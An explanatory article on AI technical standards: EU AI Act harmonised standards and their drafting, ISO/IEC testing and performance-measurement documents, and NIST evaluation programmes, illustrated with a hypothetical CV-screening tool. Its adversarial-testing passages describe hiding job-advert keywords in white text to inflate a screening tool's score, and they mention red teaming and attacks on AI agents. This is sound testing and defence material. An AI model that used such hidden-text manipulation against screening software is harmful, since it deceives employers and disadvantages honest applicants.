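# Technical standards for AI testing and data management, and how they are applied to deployed systems

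## What are AI technical standards, and when must anyone follow them?

A technical standard is a published document, agreed through a recognised body, that sets out requirements, methods or definitions for repeated use. Standards cover things like the dimensions of screws and how laboratories measure lead in drinking water. Since the late 2010s, standards bodies have also worked on standards for artificial intelligence, covering how to test a system before release, how to manage the data it learns from, how to measure and report its performance, and what records it should keep while in use. Most are voluntary, and a company has to follow one only when a law, a contract or a court attaches a consequence to it. The European Union has gone furthest in doing this through the AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose.

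### Who writes them

Two international organisations, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), share a committee on AI called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Its European counterpart is JTC 21, which two regional bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal, lists 44 published SC 42 standards and 48 in development as of July 2026. For JTC 21, it lists 18 published and 35 in development. EU law also recognises a third European standards body, ETSI, which grew out of telecommunications, but the request for standards on high-risk AI systems under the AI Act went to CEN and CENELEC.

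Experts join these committees through their national standards bodies. An expert on JTC 21 is appointed by the Danish or Irish body, for example, regardless of who pays the expert's salary. This matters in the dispute over who drafts the standards. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, and each member must adopt a finished European Standard as a national standard without changing it.

The United States relies more on a government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary guidance and runs its own tests. China has a separate system of national standards. European and international bodies share a lot of material, and an agreement between CEN and ISO allows a European standard to refer to an international one or adopt it in full. The European Commission prefers this approach when the international standard fits EU law; otherwise, JTC 21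 has to write a new one.

### Shall, should, and the technical report

Whether a sentence in a standard binds its user depends on the verb. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) gives the convention: "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. For example, if a clause said "the provider shall record the origin of each dataset", an auditor who found no record would have found a failure. If the clause said "should" instead, the auditor would have, at most, a question to ask. Clauses and annexes are also labelled normative or informative. A user must satisfy the normative text to claim conformity, while informative text explains or illustrates.

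A technical report (marked TR in its number) is purely informative. For example, StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a planned report on how the AI Act standards fit together, which will contain no requirements or guidance and give companies that use it no legal benefit. A technical specification (TS) is closer to a full standard and can contain requirements, but committees use it when a subject is still developing or when they have not fully agreed.

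A document's title is a poor guide to whether it sets requirements or only gives guidance. "Data governance and quality for AI within the European context" is a technical report from 2024, although its title suggests Europe's rules on AI data. The actual requirements are meant to go in prEN 18284, which JTC 21 has not finished ("pr" marks a draft). The difference matters legally because a document containing only guidance cannot support a claim of compliance with the AI Act, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's in-house Joint Research Centre (JRC). The JRC also warns against standards with a large number of requirements that are too abstract to check.

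### Five kinds of standard

Standards also differ in what they cover. A management system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, including who is responsible, what it documents and how it corrects mistakes. A process standard sets out the steps of one piece of work, such as managing risk or reducing bias in a model. A test method standard describes a test in enough detail that two laboratories should get comparable results. A measure standard gives definitions and formulas for quantities such as the completeness of a dataset or the error rate of a classifier. A product standard sets requirements for the system itself, such as which events it must log.

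Different kinds of standard support different claims. A company can conform to a management system standard and still release a weak product, because the auditor examines procedures. A test method produces a result but does not determine whether that result is good enough. The JRC's main criticism of the international documents is similar. They tend to focus on the organisation using AI and risks to its objectives, whereas the AI Act concerns how a product may affect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

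Many documents fit more than one kind, so the labels in the table below are approximate. The statuses come from Portail Qualité's July 2026 sheet and, for the European texts, from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline its research service updated on 21 October 2026.

| Area | Main document | Kind | Status in late 2026 | Related document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test methodology | ISO/IEC 42119 series, testing of AI | Test method | Series incomplete, work continuing | prEN 18281, evaluation of computer vision: in development |
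| Data management | ISO/IEC 5259 series, data quality | Measure and process | Published | prEN 18284, quality and governance of datasets: in development |
| Performance | ISO/IEC 4213, performance measurement | Measure | In development | ISO/IEC 23282, evaluation of language systems: in development |
| Robustness | ISO/IEC 24029 series, robustness of neural networks | Test method | Published | ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, functional safety: in development |
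| Bias | ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024, treatment of unwanted bias | Process | Published | prEN 18283, managing bias: in development |
| Logging and monitoring | ISO/IEC 24970, AI system logging | Product | In development | prEN 18229-1, logging: in development |
| Organisational quality | EN 18286:2026, quality management | Management system | Published; cited in the EU's Official Journal in October 2026 | ISO/IEC 42001:2023, AI management system: published |

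One European draft, prEN 18228 on risk management, doesn't fit in a single row because the other standards depend on it. A provider is supposed to choose its data checks and accuracy thresholds based on the risks it has found. JTC 21 had not finished this draft either.

The testing documents are late partly because AI systems don't behave consistently enough for conventional standards, which assume a stable method that independent parties can apply with consistent results. Bisconti and Galisai note that the same AI model can produce different outputs from the same input in apparently the same configuration, and that providers update their models often. They propose requiring a measured property to stay stable under controlled variation, rather than requiring identical outputs. That is sensible, but people must then agree on how much variation is acceptable, and a limit set for a retail chatbot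 will not be adequate for a diagnostic tool.

### How a voluntary text gains force

A legislature can make a standard compulsory by writing it into a statute. It can also leave the standard voluntary and reward those who follow it, as Europe does.

A contract can make a standard binding without legislation. If a hospital's purchase agreement requires a supplier to follow a standard, a supplier that departs from it is in breach of contract. Standards can also affect suppliers earlier, during procurement. When a public authority makes certification to a standard a condition of its tender, suppliers are not obliged to get certified, but those without the certificate lose the bid.

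Courts can also give standards legal weight. A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care may consider what the published standards recommended at the time, even if no law mentioned them. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), which arose from an Irish dispute over building stone, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. These are European standards that the Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal in support of a law. Private bodies write them, and a company may choose another way to comply with the law, but the Court can interpret them.

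### From request to presumption of conformity

The AI Act describes in general terms what a high-risk system must achieve and leaves the engineering detail to harmonised standards, as the EU has done for product safety since 1985. An AI system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose the Act lists, such as hiring or credit scoring, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product.

The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, which identifies the legal provisions the standards must support and sets a deadline. For the AI Act, it asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements). CEN and CENELEC accepted the request, and JTC 21 began drafting the standards.

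European Commission officials attend the meetings but do not vote or draft. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that seven officials attend. It also described a full review of the drafts in February 2025, in which about a dozen officials found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

When a draft is ready, the national bodies put it out for public enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains that anyone in a member country can comment, including people who belong to no standards organisation. The national bodies vote at this stage and normally vote again on the revised text. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to shorten the procedure for delayed AI standards, a measure they called exceptional and temporary. Their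 *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says they can skip the second, formal vote if the enquiry result is positive, in which case comments are held for the next version of the standard. Because the enquiry is the only stage open to outsiders, their comments cannot change the current edition when the formal vote is skipped.

The finished text goes back to the Commission, whose staff compare it with the law. Under a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible. Annex Z maps the clauses of the standard to the articles of the law. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.

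That citation creates the presumption of conformity. A provider (the party that develops a system or places it on the market) that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. A provider that doesn't follow the standard may still be compliant, but it has to produce and defend its own proof. The presumption covers only the legal requirements mapped in the annex. If a member state or the European Parliament objects to a cited standard, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference, which limits or ends the presumption.

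### What has legal effect in late 2026

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was law, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. A revised request in June 2025 moved it to August 2025, which they also missed.

The first standard to be completed was EN 18286:2026, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows a formal approval vote closing on 11 June, which suggests that the standard did not take the shortcut of skipping that vote. It was on sale by the end of July but had no legal effect until 14 October 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records it as applicable from that date through Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

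The draft of EN 18286 that went out for comment in October 2025 has clauses on identifying the legal requirements that apply, design, verification, data management, suppliers, changes to a system, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. An annex covers consulting affected people about fundamental rights. A medical device maker that already runs a quality system can build the new requirements into it. In the draft's introduction, "quality" means compliance with all the AI Act requirements that apply to providers, so a claim to conform to EN 18286 concerns how a company organises its compliance and gives little information about how often its product is right.

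The Commission could have accepted ISO/IEC 42001, the international management system standard against which companies already seek certification. It rejected the standard because it found that ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by risk and in the purpose of the management system. Under the Commission's own checklist, a harmonised standard should regulate the product and its design, and should not impose requirements on a company's competence or resources, yet the draft of EN 18286 has clauses headed "Competence" and "Resources". This is hard to avoid because Article 17 of the Act requires a quality management system, but it shows how far a procedure built for physical goods has been stretched to cover AI.

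According to the Parliament's October timeline, the remaining standards are still in development, including the drafts on data, bias, risk and evaluating accuracy. A provider of a hiring tool can therefore claim a presumption of conformity for its quality system, but must show by its own means that its data are representative and its error rates acceptable. Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to fill such gaps by writing "common specifications". The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, though it was considering guidance.

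By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and agents. It points their developers to a Code of Practice, which helps them comply but does not give them a presumption of conformity.

In June 2026, Parliament and Council approved an amendment to the AI Act that postponed its duties for high-risk systems (Council of the EU, 2026). Recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) lists the late standards among the reasons, along with the slow creation of national authorities. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, originally due in August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. EN 18286 therefore gives a presumption of conformity with duties that are more than a year off, and JTC 21 has until then to finish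 the other standards. Because late standards helped postpone the law, the drafting committee has more influence over it than the word "voluntary" suggests.

### Who drafts, and who may read

In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. A standard on bias requires more of this interpretation than one for crash helmets, because its writers must decide which differences between groups a provider has to look for and what counts as having dealt with them.

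In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 78 of JTC 21's 143 members (55%) came from companies or consultancies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM, while 9% came from civil society (Euronews, 2025). The European Commission (2025) had told the group that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies and that it "is not responsible for the content they produce". The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, and she opened an inquiry in September 2025. She asked, among other things, how the Commission's answer was consistent with the *James Elliott* judgment, in which the Court had required the Commission to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail.

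In its reply, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the result, but maintained that technical content is a matter for the standards bodies. It defended industry's role on the grounds that the work needs engineers and that companies are the main users of the result. It argued that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would prevent AI providers from taking part at all. It also pointed to the consumer, trade union, environmental and small-business organisations that follow JTC 21 with EU funding. The small-business organisation chairs the working group responsible for the quality management standard. The Commission conceded that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the work.

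It also disputed the numbers, saying that in a questionnaire launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The two figures may be closer than they look. The campaigners' count leaves 45% outside companies and consultancies, and the "independents" category could easily move the total by several points, depending on whether it includes self-employed consultants. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the results are on a platform that requires a login, and the membership list there shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The committee's code of conduct also bars participants from revealing who said what, or who they work for, without consent.

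Access to the standards is a separate problem, because standards bodies earn part of their income by selling them. In March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org*, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in the disclosure of harmonised standards, since they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose them, but only once they are cited. On this interpretation, the public has had a right to see EN 18286 since October 2026, but has no right to see the drafts on data or bias, the minutes of the meetings or the experts' contributions. The Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect and that releasing it would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This argument is legally coherent, but it means that, except during the enquiry, when the public can read and comment on a complete draft, people have no right to read a standard until the choices in it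 have been made.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with taking concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and with meaningfully reviewing the substance of a standard before approving it. She was less satisfied with transparency. Her office's announcement of 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), asked the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies open up their procedures. An Ombudsman can only make suggestions, and CEN and CENELEC are outside her mandate because they are private bodies.

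## How do the standards say an AI system should be tested?

The European drafts on data and accuracy are unfinished, so a company that wants to test an AI system against a published standard has to use an international one. The main one is ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a technical specification from November 2025 that adapts ISO's software testing standards to AI (ISO, 2025). It describes a process for deciding what to test and leaves many of the decisions to the tester.

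### Why ordinary software testing is not enough

Testing a payroll program is fairly simple. Tax law specifies the deduction on a given salary, so a tester can work out the right answer and compare it with the program's output. If the program makes a mistake, it will normally repeat it on the next run, and a programmer can trace it to a line of code.

A tool that scores CVs is harder to test because its developers did not write the scoring rule. They trained a model on examples, such as past applications and recruiters' decisions on them. They can specify that the tool must return a score between 0 and 100 within two seconds, but no document gives the correct score for a particular CV. Testers call a source of correct answers an "oracle". ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report on testing AI-based systems, identifies the lack of an oracle as the main challenge, because testers struggle to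 determine the expected result and therefore whether the system has passed (ISO, 2020).

Past decisions are only a partial substitute. A tester can hold back some old applications and check whether the tool's decisions match the recruiters'. The recruiters' decisions then serve as "ground truth", but ISO notes that this term does not imply that the labels match the real world. In hiring they often won't, because the records show only whom recruiters chose, and the employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done the job. A tool that matches 95% of past decisions may have learned the recruiters' mistakes as well as their good judgement.

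The variation in outputs that Bisconti and Galisai noted also makes testing harder. Many generative models select their words partly at random, so the same CV might score 71 in one run and 68 in the next. A system's surroundings can change too. ISO's (2025) draft on verifying AI systems gives the example of driverless cars, which developers have tested among human drivers. Traffic will change as driverless cars become common, and it may be hard to know in advance what result a test should give. The draft adds that consistent behaviour is not always desirable, because some systems need to adapt.

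Programmers often measure how thorough their tests are by counting the lines or branches of code that the tests run. This works less well for a neural network, which runs much the same code for every input and whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. A tester can run every line and still know little about how the model treats an unusual CV.

### The process, step by step

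TS 42119-2 builds on ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a series of standards for testing any kind of software. (IEEE is an international association of engineers.) Part 1 introduces the concepts, and parts 2, 3 and 4 cover test processes, test documents and techniques for designing tests. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 20246, covers reviews, in which people examine a document or a dataset without running the system.

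The clauses of TS 42119-2 on processes, risks and test levels contain three requirements marked "shall". Testing must follow the processes in 29119-2, and the records must follow 29119-3. The organisation must also determine an appropriate treatment for each risk that testing can address, based on how exposed it is to that risk. Most of the rest of these clauses is explanation or advice. ISO (2025) sells the document for 159 Swiss francs, and a company that wants to conform also needs the two 29119 software standards.

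Testing starts with identifying risks. ISO defines a risk as the probability of a negative event combined with its severity, and suggests looking for risks in six areas: the development and operating processes, the system's functions, the model, the data, the inputs and the outputs. Testers can also use checklists of quality characteristics. They should identify the stakeholders and use the same list of stakeholders throughout. ISO counts people affected by a decision as stakeholders, so the list for a hiring tool includes job applicants as well as the recruiters who buy it.

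The team estimates the likelihood and consequences of each risk, combines them into a level of exposure, ranks the risks and decides what to do about each one. If testing can help, the team bases the test's objective on the risk. For example, if a tool might favour certain names, the objective is to find out whether scores change when only the name changes. Testing can't treat every risk, and ISO gives a shortage of trained program designers as an example of a risk that testing does not directly address. An organisation may also accept a risk, transfer it to someone else or write a contingency plan.

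The next decision is the test level, meaning the stage at which a test takes place and what it examines. Ordinary software goes through unit testing of small pieces of code, integration testing of how the pieces work together, system testing of the whole, and acceptance testing with its users. TS 42119-2 adds two levels, which typically come between unit and integration testing. Data quality testing examines the data used to produce the model. Model testing checks whether the model performs acceptably in its intended context, and typically covers risks such as bias and incorrect results. A system with several models needs both levels for each model.

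These extra levels help because problems are easier to trace before the parts are combined. If a finished CV tool gives nurses poor scores, the cause could be a lack of nurses in the training data, a model that learned the wrong pattern, or a file reader that drops the names of nursing qualifications. Testing the data, the model and the file reader separately can show which of these is the cause.

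The team then chooses types of test and techniques for designing them. In one common technique, equivalence partitioning, testers divide the possible inputs into groups that the system should treat alike and test some from each group. For CVs, the groups might be file formats, languages or lengths of career. Coverage for this technique is the share of groups tested. Some testing is static, such as reviewing a dataset, and some is dynamic, meaning that testers run the system and observe its output.

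A test plan under 29119 also needs completion criteria, which set out when testing can stop. They might require the team to run every planned test and leave no serious fault open. The plan sets them in advance because a team that has seen the results can choose criteria it has already met. The team then runs the tests and records the plan, the test cases, the results and any incidents. For a learned system, it makes sense to also record the model version, the model's settings and the data version, because nobody can repeat the test without them.

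One weakness in this process is that ISO describes consequences as those for "a delivered product or the project". The JRC makes a similar criticism of international AI standards, which it says concentrate on risks to the organisation. An applicant whom a tool wrongly rejects suffers a loss, but the supplier may never hear about it, and a team that thinks mainly about its project could rate that risk as low.

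### Testing without knowing the right answer

Metamorphic testing works without an oracle by checking how two outputs relate to each other. The tester changes the input in a way whose effect on the output is known, then checks whether that effect occurs. Suppose a tester doesn't know the sine of 37 degrees but wants to check a program that calculates sines. The sine of an angle always equals the sine of 180 degrees minus that angle, so the program should return the same number for 37 and 143 degrees. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong.

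The same approach works for CVs. If *f(x)* is the score of a CV *x*, and *x′* is the same CV with a different name, then *f(x′)* should equal *f(x)*. If *x″* is the original CV plus a qualification that the job advertisement asks for, then *f(x″)* should be at least as high as *f(x)*. Testers can apply these rules, called metamorphic relations, to thousands of CVs without deciding what score any CV deserves.

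When outputs vary between runs, a tester has to separate the effect of changing the input from random variation. Suppose a tool scores a CV five times and returns 70, 72, 71, 69 and 73, an average of 71. With a different name, the same CV gets 66, 64, 65, 67 and 63, an average of 65. The two sets don't overlap, so the name probably matters. If the averages differed by only one point, the tester would need more runs and a statistical method for deciding how many. Bisconti and Galisai's proposal to require stable results under controlled variation could be written as a list of changes that shouldn't affect the result, with an agreed tolerance for each.

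A system can pass these tests and still be useless. For example, a tool that gives every CV a score of 50 satisfies both of the relations above. The tester also has to decide which changes should have no effect. Metamorphic testing can show whether an applicant's postcode affects the score, but people may disagree about whether it should. An employer might argue that distance matters for a job with night shifts, while others would reply that postcodes often reveal ethnicity or income.

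TR 29119-11 also covers other techniques, including back-to-back testing (ISO, 2020), in which the tester gives the same inputs to two versions of a system, or to two different systems, and examines the cases where they disagree. This also does not need a known answer, but it misses any mistake that both systems make.

In adversarial testing, the tester looks for inputs that make the system fail, as an attacker would. For example, a change to a picture too slight for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a different answer. With a CV tool, an applicant might copy skills from the job advertisement into their CV in white text on a white background, invisible to a recruiter but readable by the software. The tester adds such text to ordinary CVs and checks whether their scores rise.

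A useful adversarial test specifies who the attacker is. An applicant can change only one CV, while a dishonest contractor might be able to alter the training data. In November 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft set of terms for this field, focused on attacks against AI agents. It classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life when they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Testers can use these categories to describe which attacks a test covered. A test may find no weakness only because the tester didn't try hard enough, so the record should include how much effort went into the search.

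### A test plan for a CV-screening tool

Consider an imaginary supplier whose tool reads a CV and a job advertisement, gives a score from 0 to 100 and shows the recruiter the 20 highest-scoring applicants. Its test team rates the likelihood and severity of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Part of its plan might look like this:

| Risk | Exposure | Test level | Test | When the test is complete |
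|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training data contain too few applicants from some groups | 4 × 5 = 20 | Data quality | Compare the groups in the data with the people who apply for such jobs | The team has checked every group that makes up over 2% of applicants |
| Recruiters ignore everyone outside the top 20 | 4 × 4 = 16 | Acceptance | Watch recruiters use the tool to fill trial vacancies | Ten recruiters have each filled two vacancies |
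| The score depends on the applicant's name | 3 × 5 = 15 | Model | Score the same CV under different names | The team has tested 500 CVs with four names each and investigated every gap over 3 points |
| The file reader loses text from CVs with two columns | 4 × 3 = 12 | Integration | Put the same CV into six layouts and compare the extracted text | The team has tested all six layouts and no section is missing |
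| Hidden text raises the score | 3 × 4 = 12 | System | Add hidden keywords to ordinary CVs | The team has tried ten methods of hiding text on 50 CVs each |

The name test alone requires 2,000 CV versions. If the team scores each version five times to allow for random variation, it has 10,000 scores to analyse. Software can handle that many easily, but a team could not if a person had to judge every result.

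TS 42119-2 sets the outline of this plan. The team has to follow the 29119-2 processes, choose tests based on risk, decide how to treat the risks that testing can address, and document the work in line with 29119-3. ISO defines test data as separate from training data, so the team can't use the same applications for both.

The team chose the figures in the table, as the process does not require a scale of 1 to 5, 500 CVs or a limit of 3 points. The team also decided which names to compare. If it used only men's and women's names common in one country, it would not learn how the tool treats names from elsewhere.

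The ratings matter most because they determine which tests the team runs. Suppose a second team regards name bias mainly as a risk to the project and gives it a severity of 2. Its exposure is then 6 instead of 15, which puts it at the bottom of the list, and the team might accept the risk without a test. An auditor could make a good case that this was not an "appropriate" treatment, since TS 42119-2 lists bias as a risk that model testing typically treats. But the team would have followed the steps in order and kept the records. A customer who knows only that both suppliers followed the standard can't tell which of them tested for name bias.

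The plan's five tests also don't measure whether the CV tool serves its purpose, which is to help employers find people who will do the job well. ISO distinguishes verification, which confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, from validation, which confirms that it meets the requirements of its intended use. To validate the tool, an employer would have to follow the performance of the people it hired, including some with low scores. This takes months or years, and few suppliers would want to delay a release for it.

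### The unfinished parts of the series

*Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), by the certification company SGS, presents part 2 as groundwork for more specialised guidance. Part 3, the furthest along, covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, which complement testing and are together called verification and validation analysis.

Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a system has a certain property. A proof might show that no change smaller than a certain size can alter a classifier's answer for a given image. Such a proof covers every possible change of that size, whereas a test can try only some of them. Proofs become difficult for large models and for properties that are hard to express mathematically, such as fairness. Simulation lets developers try situations that would be dangerous or rare in reality, such as a child running in front of a driverless car. According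 to the draft from ISO, formal methods can be used from early in development, whereas simulation requires a prototype. Evaluation includes statistical analysis and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule).

The draft of part 3 went to a vote between July and September 2025 and back to the committee in October. ISO (2026) registered a second final draft for approval on 6 February 2026. The document offers guidance and does not prescribe a single approach for all systems.

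Part 7 will cover red teaming, in which a group deliberately attacks or misuses a system to find its weaknesses. ISO (2025) registered the project in April 2025. Its scope includes choosing objectives, identifying possible routes of attack, and planning and carrying out the exercise in line with the 29119 processes. This could make companies' red teaming easier to compare, since they can currently use the term for very different amounts of work.

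Part 8 will cover generative systems that take a text prompt and return text. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems* reported that Singapore proposed it, with a focus on benchmarking and red teaming. ISO lists it as an approved work item for which a working group has prepared a draft. It is meant to build on two other unfinished standards, part 7 and ISO/IEC 23282, which covers the evaluation of language systems. It will not cover image generators, and it is unclear how much it will help test agents that use text to operate other software. Companies that test chatbots today can therefore use the general process in part 2, but no finished part of the series is written for such systems.

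### NIST's approach

NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2) as a draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". The framework applies to anything from a simple statistical model to an AI agent. Like TS 42119-2, it helps an organisation design its own assessment, but it starts from what the organisation wants to know, whereas the ISO process starts from risks.

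*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the framework's four stages. An organisation first sets out its objectives ("articulate and organize"). An employer, for example, might want to know whether a CV tool works for warehouse jobs as well as office jobs. The organisation then decides what to measure and designs the assessment ("define and construct"), carries it out ("apply and measure"), and interprets the results and considers what decision they support ("synthesize and interrogate"). NIST calls the assessment's activities Events and Tools. They produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the employer, the concept might be equal treatment, and one activity might be the name test.

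The draft also warns about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target. A developer who tunes a model to do well on a particular benchmark may raise its score without making it more useful. NIST therefore recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, including tests in real conditions. (It deals with automated benchmarks in a separate draft, AI 800-2.)

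Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, welcomes the lack of a standard list of tests. He argues that organisations can become very good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He expects pressure to turn this framework into a checklist as well. He would ask what an evaluation was meant to find out, why the organisation chose its measurements, what limited the results and what the evaluation did not test.

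The last question is probably the most useful one for a buyer, because the framework's flexibility lets a supplier choose objectives its product will meet, and two suppliers that follow the framework may produce results that nobody can compare. The vocabulary isn't settled either. NIST's first request to commenters was for views on what testing, evaluation, verification and validation mean. It is also preparing a text on the subject for standards bodies to use as a starting point, and NIST's *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation* includes a planned clause on the difference between evaluation and testing.

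Another NIST programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), does make systems comparable. NIST runs the tests itself, on data that the models' developers have not seen. This addresses contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data and a high score may partly reflect memorisation. Public benchmarks are vulnerable because developers often train models on large amounts of internet text, which may include the questions and answers.

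Participants can provide data or models. A data provider submits an unpublished dataset with a task and learns how leading models perform on it. A model provider learns how its model compares with others using the same data and scoring. Under the road map NIST (2026) published on 24 July, public results will name each model and include a measure of uncertainty, so a developer can't submit a model and publish only its good scores.

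AITE started with three tests, each of which gives the model text and an image and requires an answer in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons), 10,000 on checking variants in the human genome and 3,000 on recognising public safety events. Each test has its own scoring rule. At launch, NIST had results from one model. NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases and eventually offer hundreds of tests.

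Keeping test data secret prevents a model from memorising it, but doesn't make the test relevant to a particular use. NIST's *FAQs* on the programme warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, and add that a published result is not an endorsement. A good score on genome images gives an employer no reason to trust a model with CVs. The employer could offer NIST a set of CVs and a ranking task, but the first phase has room for very few new tests. NIST will choose them by how easy they are to add and how much impact it expects them to have.

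## How is performance measured, and how certain is the result?

Testing the CV-screening tool produces thousands of scores and decisions. To report how well the tool works, its supplier has to choose which mistakes to count, divide them by the right total, and estimate how much the result might change with a different set of CVs. ISO has standardised much of the counting for systems that sort items into classes. This is harder to do for language models, and most published scores for them have no margin of error.

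### Counting mistakes

A classifier is a model that assigns items to classes, such as "select" and "reject". Testers compare its answers with the correct ones in a table called a confusion matrix. Suppose a panel of recruiters reads 1,000 applications and judges 40 of the applicants suitable. A classifier selects 30 applicants, 20 of whom the panel judged suitable.

| | Panel: suitable | Panel: unsuitable |
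|---|---|---|
| Tool selects | 20 true positives (TP) | 10 false positives (FP) |
| Tool rejects | 20 false negatives (FN) | 950 true negatives (TN) |

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 4213, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), defines the usual measures:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning | Result here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | Share of all decisions that are right | 970/1,000 = 97% |
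| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of those selected who are suitable | 20/30 = 67% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of suitable people whom the tool selects | 20/40 = 50% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of unsuitable people whom the tool selects | 10/960 = 1% |
| F1 score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Precision and recall combined (their harmonic mean) | 40/70 = 0.57 |

The tool is 97% accurate but misses half of the suitable applicants. Only 4% of applicants are suitable, so a program that rejected everybody would be 96% accurate. ISO warns that accuracy can be the wrong measure when one class is much larger than the other, as it usually is in hiring, fraud detection and medical screening.

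Precision also depends on who applies. If 200 of the 1,000 applicants were suitable and the tool kept the same recall and false positive rate, it would select 100 suitable people and about 8 unsuitable ones, raising its precision from 67% to 92%. A supplier can therefore report better precision by testing on a stronger pool of applicants, without improving the tool.

Since the tool produces a score, its users also have to pick a cut-off. A lower cut-off finds more of the suitable applicants but also lets through more of the unsuitable ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every cut-off, and a precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. ISO recommends the precision-recall curve for unbalanced data, because a false positive rate of 1% can seem small even when false positives make up a third of the people selected.

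### What the ISO documents require beyond the formulas

TS 4213 is useful mainly for its rules on comparing models fairly. Testers must use the same test data for every model they compare, and those data must not overlap with the training data. Developers must not use any information from the test set to adjust a model's settings, so they need a separate "validation set" for that.

Training and test sets can share information even when they have no files in common. ISO gives the example of a model that distinguishes native from non-native Spanish speakers, with several recordings of each person. If one person's recordings appear in both sets, the model can get the answer right by recognising the voice, which it couldn't do with a stranger. ISO calls this information leakage. A related problem, the channel effect, arises when the way the data was collected reveals the answer. If all the cat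 pictures are high-resolution and all the dog pictures low-resolution, a model may learn to distinguish the resolutions rather than the animals.

The labels used as correct answers need checking too. ISO suggests measuring how far the people who label the data agree, for instance with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance. Suppose two recruiters each consider 4% of applicants suitable. If each picked that 4% at random, they would still agree on about 92% of applications, because both would reject most of them. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An accuracy of 97% measured against labels like these would mean little.

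TS 4213 covers only classification. Its successor, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, will also cover models that predict quantities, group similar items or recommend things. ISO registered a draft on 29 May 2026, and ISO/IEC has sent it to its members for enquiry. The CV tool shows recruiters a ranked top 20, so it may fit the recommendation part better than the classification part.

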